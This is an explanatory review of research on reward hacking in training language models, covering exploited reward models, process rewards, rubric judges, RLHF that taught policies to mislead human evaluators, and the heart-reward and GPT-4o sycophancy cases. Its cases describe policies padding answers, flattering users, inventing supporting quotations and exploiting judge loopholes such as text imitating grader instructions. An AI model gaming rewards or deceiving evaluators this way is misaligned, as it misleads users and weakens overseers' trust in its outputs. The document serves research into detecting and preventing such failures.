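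Penalties reduced such habits but did not eliminate the common ones. At the end of training, counselling replies triggered fewer than two of the discovered criteria on average, compared with more than four without penalties. The penalties also raised peak performance and slowed the decline that followed, but they may not have stopped overoptimisation, since performance still fell from its peak by 0.12 points in counselling and 1.6 in writing.

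About half of the counselling gain comes from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural rather than formulaic. The penalties target nearly the same thing. The gain was 1.14 points on this criterion and 0.19 points on clinical accuracy. GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and graded the conversations, but the gaps were at least as large when two other language models regraded them. No clinician judged the trained policies, and the counselling comparison uses one run of each kind.

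Some of the penalties could cause harm. Two of the 20 counselling penalties lower the reward for hedged wording, such as "tell me if this misses the mark". Penalizing hedging directly could raise the policy's stated confidence even more than a length penalty does, but Baldo and colleagues did not measure confidence.

They also tested whether longer conversations would prevent the problem. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, so the reward model also received the policy's earlier replies and might score repetitive replies lower. The benchmark score again rose and then fell without penalties, but stayed high with them.

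### Retraining on the discovered exploits

Developers could use the flaws Dynalize lists to fix the reward model instead of adding penalties. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. They built about 15,000 new pairs from answers produced during training. In each pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, while the rejected answer triggered at least one penalty. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000. Accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%.

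A policy trained on the new reward model overoptimised in the same way, with MindEval scores rising and then falling. Dynalize found 15 penalties in a run with this reward model, and Baldo and colleagues describe them as mostly different from the first 20. The new penalties include ones for asking how an exercise felt before the patient had tried it, and for prescribing a detailed plan instead of asking a question. Another is for ending a conversation with a bare "Night.", the opposite of the padding that many of the original penalties describe. The retraining may have taught the reward model to overvalue short replies.

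However, the two lists overlap more than "mostly different" suggests. At least five of the 15 entries in the second list describe habits from the first: two concern several questions in one reply, two concern restating the patient's words, and one concerns unrequested explanations. This suggests that retraining did not fully remove the known exploits and that the policy found others. Some of the old habits may have become rarer, but the lists don't show how common each one was.

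The new pairs may also have corrected too little. The old reward model helped to choose the preferred answers, so they retain any of its biases that the penalties missed. One round of retraining can't show that retraining always fails, and repeated rounds reduced overoptimisation in Wolf and colleagues' smaller experiments. But the result does show why a list of penalties has to keep changing. Dynalize reacts to exploits only after they have appeared in several answers and doesn't correct the reward model's errors, so it has to keep running throughout policy training.

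### Rewards for tokens and steps

Shaping can also change when the reward arrives. A single score for the finished answer gives little guidance on which parts deserve credit. One remedy is to spread that score over the tokens, so that a score of 2.0 might become 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3 for the three parts of an answer. As long as the parts always add up to the original score, the optimal policy stays the same. Redistribution can speed up learning, but it doesn't remove undeserved points from the total, so the policy may learn to exploit them sooner.

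Process reward models add new information by scoring each step, but adding up those scores creates a new problem. Suppose a process reward model gives a three-step solution 0.9, −0.4 and 0.5, where the second step contains a mistake:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, −0.4, 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| With an empty opening step | 0.9, 0.9, −0.4, 0.5 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
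| With the mistake corrected | 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Stopped after the first step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When step rewards are summed, adding a step such as "Let us consider the problem carefully" increases the reward more than correcting the mistake does. If the minimum is used instead, the extra step earns nothing and correcting the mistake raises the reward.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) train with the minimum step score. Steps up to and including the worst one receive the worst step's score, and later steps receive zero. The three steps of the original solution therefore get −0.4, −0.4 and 0. Under the sum of present and future rewards, they would get 1.0, 0.1 and 0.5, so even the mistaken step would earn a positive reward. To implement the minimum, Cheng and colleagues multiply each step's score $r$ by a weight proportional to $e^{-r/T}$. At their setting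 of $T = 0.1$, nearly all the weight in this example falls on the worst step.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 maths problems, using a process reward model trained on human labels for each solution step. When the reward was based on the sum of the step scores, the 7B maths model collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 its average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. In one example from training, the steps that planned the solution scored higher than those that carried it out, so the model had an incentive to plan without solving the problem. When the reward was based on the minimum step score instead, the same model reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% it scored when trained by checking final answers, and it needed about 30% as many training steps to match that method's accuracy.

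But the minimum only delayed reward hacking. Around step 270, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply, and all the runs that relied on the process reward model alone had this problem. The policies had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. This is probably because adding a step can never raise the minimum (last row of the table), so a policy that can't solve a problem does best to stop before it makes a mistake. Cheng and colleagues blame the design of the process reward model, which scores each step without taking into account whether anything follows, so a harmless opening gets a high score even if it is the whole answer.

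Checking the final answer removes this incentive, because an empty answer is never correct. Cheng and colleagues supplied correct answers for a tenth of the problems and added a reward for matching them. With the minimum score, training then remained stable and the 7B maths model's average rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of the gain over the process reward alone came from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, and the average on the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. The two other base models improved by 2 and 3 points. With summed scores, training still collapsed at step 25 despite the added reward.

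The mixture can still fail if the process reward has too much weight. When Cheng and colleagues doubled its weight on the general 7B model, training collapsed at step 365. Long, highly repetitive answers had begun to pass the final-answer check five steps earlier, and the process reward model did not penalize them. Giving such answers zero reward hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

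## Experiments with language models as judges and rubric graders

Checking final answers kept Cheng and colleagues' training stable, but it only works when somebody knows the correct answer. Medical advice and research summaries have no answer key, so developers use language models to grade them, usually against a rubric.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual arrangement. Each prompt comes with its own list of criteria. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is negative if a good answer should avoid the thing described. The judge decides whether each criterion holds ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$), and the reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

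$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure tablets:

| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Names a safer painkiller | 2 | no | 0 |
| Recommends a dose without knowing the user's history | −4 | no | 4 |

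The answer earns 12 of 14 points, a reward of 0.86. Two kinds of error can make this reward too high. The judge might wrongly decide that the answer names a safer painkiller, which would raise the reward to 1. The answer might also call ibuprofen an antibiotic, which would not lower the reward because no criterion mentions it.

A scalar reward model returns only a number, whereas a language model judge can explain each verdict in text. Developers can also change what a judge rewards by editing a sentence in its rubric, while a scalar model would need new preference pairs and more training. But a judge is still a learned scorer and can share a scalar model's biases. For example, GPT-4 Turbo showed a preference for bold type in Zhang and colleagues' formatting tests.

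Since at least 2024, researchers have also trained reward models to write out their reasoning before giving a score. These models combine features of conventional reward models and language-model judges, and their training data still shape what they reward.

### When stronger judges reject the credit

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science prompts, using two judges, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers with the same rubrics, but the policy never trained on its verdicts.

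Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They measured what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
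| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. The rejection rate rose by a similar amount for 14B and 32B policies.

Some of this rise may come from inconsistent judging rather than new exploits. A criterion that the judge grades inconsistently can lose its credit at one checkpoint and count as newly credited at the next. As real improvements run out, such criteria make up a larger share of the new credits. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, are separate evidence that training with the weak judge did harm. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at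 the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 describe why each of 53,447 undeserved credits had occurred, and grouped the descriptions:

- In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts.
- In 35%, the judge read something into the answer that it didn't state, or overlooked a missing reason or qualification.
- In 29%, the answer was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea, but did not make the required claim.

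The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. That mix also barely changed during training, so the policy seems to have produced more of the same errors, not new kinds.

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the paper also proposes a warning sign that can be computed without a judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the measure is based on how much less probable those answers are under the policy when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, the measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Any two quantities that rise and then level off will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence.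 That evidence comes from four main runs and the repeats with larger policies.

### Answers that satisfy the rubric but get worse

A stronger judge cannot penalise something that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the starting model with the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

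The likely reason is that a list of things to include is much easier to write than a list of everything that could go wrong. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, disclaimer or format. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that the answer avoided something undesirable. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and avoidance criteria met fell slightly.

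The answers also became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The number of false claims can rise even if the policy's error rate per claim stays the same. At an error rate of 5%, an answer with 10 claims contains half an error on average, and one with 40 claims contains two. If the rubric rewards the extra claims without checking whether they are true, the policy scores higher by adding them, even when some are false.

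HealthBench has the same imbalance, with 76% of its weight on presence criteria, so the strong-judge policy's rising score there doesn't show that its answers improved overall. The rubric-free comparison involved no people, and the panel may simply dislike long answers, though that would not by itself explain the lower marks for factual correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether adding negative criteria would solve the problem, and they ran each configuration only once.

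### Adding a known bias to a judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The noise does not systematically raise the score of any kind of answer, so during reward hacking the average of $B$ rises while average true quality stays flat or falls.

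With a real judge, nobody can observe the three terms separately, so Wang and colleagues added a bias of their own. One judge graded each answer against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had a chosen feature. The bonus was large, since they counted any rubric score above 0.5 as success. The four features were particular words, blessings, self-praise and a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one for health.

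The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, but at very different times. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
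| Health | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The policy generally exploited features earlier when they correlated with success, presumably because training reinforced them along with the good answers. The rank correlation is −0.83, just short of statistical significance with six runs. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two settings without hacking, the policy produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus within the training run.

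Rewarding self-praise did the most damage. On a separate test of instruction following, the starting model scored 31.7, the policy trained without a bonus scored 33.3, and the policy rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7. On HealthBench, they scored 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1, respectively.

The experiment can also test monitoring tools, because the researchers know roughly when hacking began. Their best detector, a language-model agent that compares early and late answers in the training log, estimated the start of hacking with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that read each step separately failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs. However, the method cannot detect the rubric judge's natural biases, because the judge's score serves as the measure of true quality.

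### Which flaw a policy finds first

A real judge has many flaws at once, and developers would like to know before training which ones matter. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges that compare an answer to a maths problem with the known solution and accept or reject it. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematical content, such as stray punctuation, an opening phrase with no reasoning after it, a bare claim to be correct, or text that imitates an instruction to the grader.

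A policy can learn such a pattern only if it produces the pattern and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues call the product of the two rates the pattern's *exposure*. Multiplying it by the number of answers per training step, 256 in their runs, gives the expected number of rewarded flawed answers per step. For three imaginary patterns:

| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Judge accepts | Rewarded answers per step |
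|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 50% | 5.1 |
| B | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |
| C | 5% | 10% | 1.3 |

Pattern A has the highest exposure, so the policy is likely to exploit it first, even though the judge accepts pattern B most readily and the policy produces pattern C most often.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues planted 14 patterns in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with flawed ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three starting policies. They measured each judge's acceptance rates on 471 problems and the policy's rates on 4,000 sampled answers per set of prompts. They then trained for 300 GRPO steps with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty.

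The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2. The number of steps before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

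A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, was more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted the two worst patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard prompts, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. One small judge built for checking answers accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and policies did not exploit it in any run.

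The rotation could not fully separate exposure from its two components, the acceptance rate and the policy's own rate, so the researchers ran six more experiments with only two planted patterns each. They chose pairs in which exposure predicted one pattern and one of its components predicted the other. Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six. The exact formula for exposure is less certain, because weighting the two rates rather unequally would also have predicted the right pattern in all 12 main runs with exploitation.

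Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once the policy mostly produces one accepted pattern, another can replace it if the judge accepts that one more often and the policy still sometimes produces it. When Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the pattern that had been exploited first, the policy exploited another instead, so the change delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps.

### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

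None of the 12 runs on easy prompts led to exploitation, compared with 12 of the 21 runs on hard prompts with planted patterns. GRPO's normalisation offers an explanation. If the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of the eight answers in a group, the mean reward is $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$, so an accepted answer has an advantage of

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

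An accepted answer has an advantage of 2.5 if it is the only one accepted in its group, but 0.5 if six are accepted. On a hard prompt, the only accepted answer may be a flawed one, and training then reinforces it strongly.

Rejected answers matter too, because their advantage is negative. Averaging over acceptance and rejection, a pattern that the judge accepts with probability $F$ has an expected advantage of about

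$$\sqrt{\tfrac{7}{8}}\;\frac{F-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

The table applies this to acceptance rates close to those at the start of training with the vulnerable judges:

| | Hard prompts ($q = 20\%$) | Easy prompts ($q = 64\%$) |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of an accepted answer | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Expected advantage of a pattern accepted 90% of the time | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Expected advantage of a pattern accepted 50% of the time | 0.7 | −0.3 |

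On easy prompts, training discourages the third row's pattern because the policy can already solve most of the problems, so an honest attempt is more likely to earn the reward than an attempt to exploit the judge's flaws. The hard and easy problems came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

### No exploitation without planted patterns

The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation, even though they used hard prompts and the most vulnerable judge. Before fine-tuning, 19 of the policy's 174,760 sampled answers matched any of the 14 patterns. A judge that accepted all of these matches would reward about 0.03 answers per step, while the lowest exposure that led to exploitation in the main runs was 1.92 per step. Each pattern exploited in the main runs had been rewarded at least 234 times beforehand, which would take about 8,000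 steps at a constant 0.03 per step.

The experiment is therefore good evidence about which of the available flaws a policy ends up exploiting, but it doesn't show how often policies find such flaws on their own. All the evidence comes from one 1.5B model working on maths problems, and the 12 runs with exploitation started from just three policies. Larger models may also find patterns that are not on the list.

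Measuring exposure should still be useful because it takes far less compute than a training run. A pattern at the 1.92 threshold would appear about 30 times in 4,000 sampled answers. Longer runs give rarer patterns time to grow, so developers would need larger samples to catch them.

### Hiding part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose scoring each prompt on a random subset of its criteria and drawing a new subset at every step. The same subset applies to all answers in a GRPO group, so their rewards remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns no reward when that criterion is left out.

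They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge on benchmarks outside the training data. Without dropout, the 8B medical policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The table shows average gold scores between steps 400 and 600:

| Policy and benchmark | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
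|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On science, the 8B policy fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks differed by at most 3.3 points across the six comparisons, so a developer who stops training at the peak gains much less from dropout than one would expect from the table. Each condition had only one run, and the better dropout rate varied with model size and subject.

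The mathematics also suggests that dropout delays exploitation of the rubric. If all criteria have equal weight, the average reward over all subsets of a given size equals the full-rubric reward, so an answer that exploits the full rubric still scores best on average. Dropout mostly adds noise to the reward, and it adds the most when an answer's lead depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues treat this argument as motivation and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

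Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward clear structure and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout, a variant that removes similar criteria as a unit, raised the gold score further at every model size. On the 8B medical task, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group lowered the average gold score from 28.2 with the ordinary rubric to 27.0.

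### Attacking a rubric before training

Dropout cannot add a missing criterion to a rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricArmor, a method that searches for missing criteria before training starts. One language model writes a bad answer that satisfies the whole rubric, a second confirms that the defect is serious, and a third revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails a criterion and a reviewer approves. In one example, the rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

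After up to seven rounds, the rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria.

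Yang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three policies with GRPO. RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rates adjusted for answer length were:

| Policy | Before training | One-step rubrics | Best competing rubrics | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
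| Qwen3 4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

RubricArmor's leads over the best competitor are small but recur across policies. The evidence that it reduces reward hacking is indirect. Its lead remains after correcting for length and style, but the reported results don't include the training reward and a gold reward over time, so they don't show whether these policies would eventually overoptimise.

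### Rubrics for questions without an answer

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested rubrics on questions that ask for a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One question asks for a single probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence includes no trials of ivermectin for prevention. One criterion in a rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit for answering 0.0%, treating a lack of trials as proof of no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gives no such probability scored 36.

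Eleven language models wrote rubrics for 150 such tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote an answer designed to exploit each rubric, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded it alongside an honest answer. Opus 5 then checked the exploiting answer against a list of claims that the evidence does and does not allow. A rubric counted as exploited if the answer violated this list and scored at least as high as the honest one. This happened in 8% to 26% of tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubrics.

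On a harder set of 45 tasks, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. High rates are expected there because Qin and colleagues chose tasks on which at least two of three reference models had already failed. Rubrics based on the list of allowed claims were never exploited on these tasks, so good rubrics for them exist, but the models had to write theirs without seeing the list.

Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. On the harder set, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for three comparisons.

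The absolute rates depend heavily on which model does the final check. For the same 45 rubrics and exploiting answers, the rate was 33% with Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. Nobody trained a policy on these rubrics, and an attacker that reads the rubric can find exploits that a policy might never sample.

### Do rubrics reduce the problem or move it?

None of these experiments trained a scalar reward model on the same prompts for comparison, so they can't show how much hacking rubrics prevent. They do suggest that the amount depends on the source of the error. A better judge makes far fewer mistakes in applying the criteria, but it can't penalise a defect that no criterion covers. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, those omissions led to long answers full of claims, much like the padding that a length-biased reward model encourages.

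Omissions from a rubric are at least easier to repair than biases in a network's weights. A developer who notices that answers contain false claims can add a criterion about accuracy, whereas one round of retraining on known exploits did not stop overoptimisation in Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment. To apply the new criterion, the judge must recognise false claims, which is harder than checking whether an answer mentions a topic.

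## Human studies and developers' reports

Language models did most of the grading in the experiments so far, even when the question was what people would prefer. Human graders may overrate a policy too, because a policy trained to win approval may learn to make its mistakes harder to notice.

### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, the policy read a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average), picked one of two answers and argued for it. In the second, it wrote Python programs, which counted as correct if they passed all of the benchmark's unit tests for the problem (34 on average).

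They trained 7B policies with PPO. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on such answers and arguments, and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two easiest unit tests, rather than a learned model's score. They chose these tests because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

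The evaluators were 35 freelancers and 10 students. The freelancers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the policy before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
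|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two unit tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, probably about 100 per task. If each answer received one verdict, each percentage would have a standard error of about 5 points, so increases of 18 to 24 points are too large to be due to chance.

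The table also contains some information about correct answers. Suppose a share $c$ of answers is correct, and evaluators approve correct answers at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. Then

$$\text{approval} - \text{wrong verdicts} = \big[ca + (1-c)f\big] - \big[c(1-a) + (1-c)f\big] = c\,(2a-1)$$

If about half of the answers were correct throughout, approval of correct answers rose by only about 2 points with the general reward model and fell by about 10 with the task-specific one. So nearly all of the extra approval after RLHF went to wrong answers.

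The evaluators' comments suggest why. Before RLHF, the policy often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when arguing for a wrong option. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent, and it invented quotations and statistics that supported its choice. The trained policy's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, though one of them passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they were not making less effort.

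As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies with correctness as the reward and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the cause was the imperfect rewards rather than reinforcement learning in general.

They also tried to detect the misleading answers from the policy's internal activations, but their classifier did little better than guessing. A similar classifier had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) interprets the weaker result as a failure to transfer between tasks, which leaves open whether the activations contain a usable signal.

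### What the models could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the published code and found two serious problems with the question-answering experiment. First, the code cut each story off after about 482 tokens before passing it to the policy. GPT-4o, asked to compare the full and shortened stories, judged that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. Second, the reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story.

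A policy that can work out 13% of the answers and guesses the rest will be right about 57% of the time. The policy's accuracy started at about 52%, so it had little room to rise, whatever the reward. The reward models couldn't check an argument against the story, so they could only score how good it sounded. In a rerun of the original set-up, the policy ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

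Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the proxy reward. When they put the missing-story problems back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. It had fallen in the rerun of the original set-up, so the choice of model or the added reasoning also matters.

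This is strong evidence against one half of the original finding, that RLHF leaves the policy no better at the task. It is weaker evidence on the other half, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would accept the 28% of answers that their improved policy still gets wrong. Those wrong answers could be even more convincing than before. They reran only the general reward model. For the programs, they point out that the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

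According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't read everything either. But the original paper doesn't mention this, and its evaluators had the passage. I therefore wouldn't call the study a measurement of ordinary RLHF.

It shows what RLHF can do when the reward is given without access to the truth. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and note that the problem has already appeared in products trained on user feedback.

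### Training on hearts

Users, unlike annotators, are not instructed or paid to check answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on user feedback and tested it on live traffic. It is a developer's report, but it includes a randomised comparison, which most such reports lack.

Users of Meta AI can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about 0.1% of replies. Meta chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active a week or two later. This is only a correlation, and retention isn't the same as benefit to the user. Han and colleagues trained an 8B reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests.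 None of those versions had been trained on the score, so the correlation shows little about how well the score predicts hearts once a chatbot is trained to raise it.

Meta then trained three versions of a 70B policy, all with a weight of 0.7 on the helpfulness reward and 0.3 on the safety reward. The weight on the heart reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with a heart weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. At a base rate of 0.1%, a million replies would get about 1,000 hearts, so these gains correspond to about 97 and 280 extra hearts. If each version received a million prompts and hearts are independent, the first gain is about two standard errors and the second about six.

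The replies also became more "bubbly", and with too much optimisation the policy began to end them with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give hearts when they close a conversation warmly. The reward model had probably learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, so the policy received a higher reward for saying goodbye.

Random assignment shows that the heart reward caused the extra hearts, but not that users were better off, because the live test counted hearts, which the policy was trained to produce. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the policies maintained helpfulness and safety, but the offline scores they report for both fell, and helpfulness fell further when the heart reward had the higher weight. The heart reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals. Filtering its training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to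 counteract this.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI never published results for its April 2025 update trained without the suspect reward, and outsiders can't check its explanation of what went wrong. Companies also choose which failures to write about, and they are more likely to explain those that users have already noticed. Such reports can show that a failure happened at scale, but they are much weaker evidence of its cause or of how common such failures are.

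OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller of two explanations. The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert writes that the ratings outweighed the primary rewards, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI makes.

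Each change had looked beneficial by itself. A hypothetical example shows how that can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 points below an honest one, and each of three changes adds 0.2 points to the flattering answer. One change leaves it 0.3 points behind, but all three together put it 0.1 points ahead. At $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of flattery by 0.002 with one change and by 7.4 with all three, so testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem.

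Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. The company decided to launch based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

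The live test had the same weakness as Meta's. OpenAI's live tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had trained the update on thumbs ratings. If users reward agreement, a more agreeable model scores better in both training and the test. The testers' unease was the only warning that came from neither this sort of metric nor an evaluation designed for something else.

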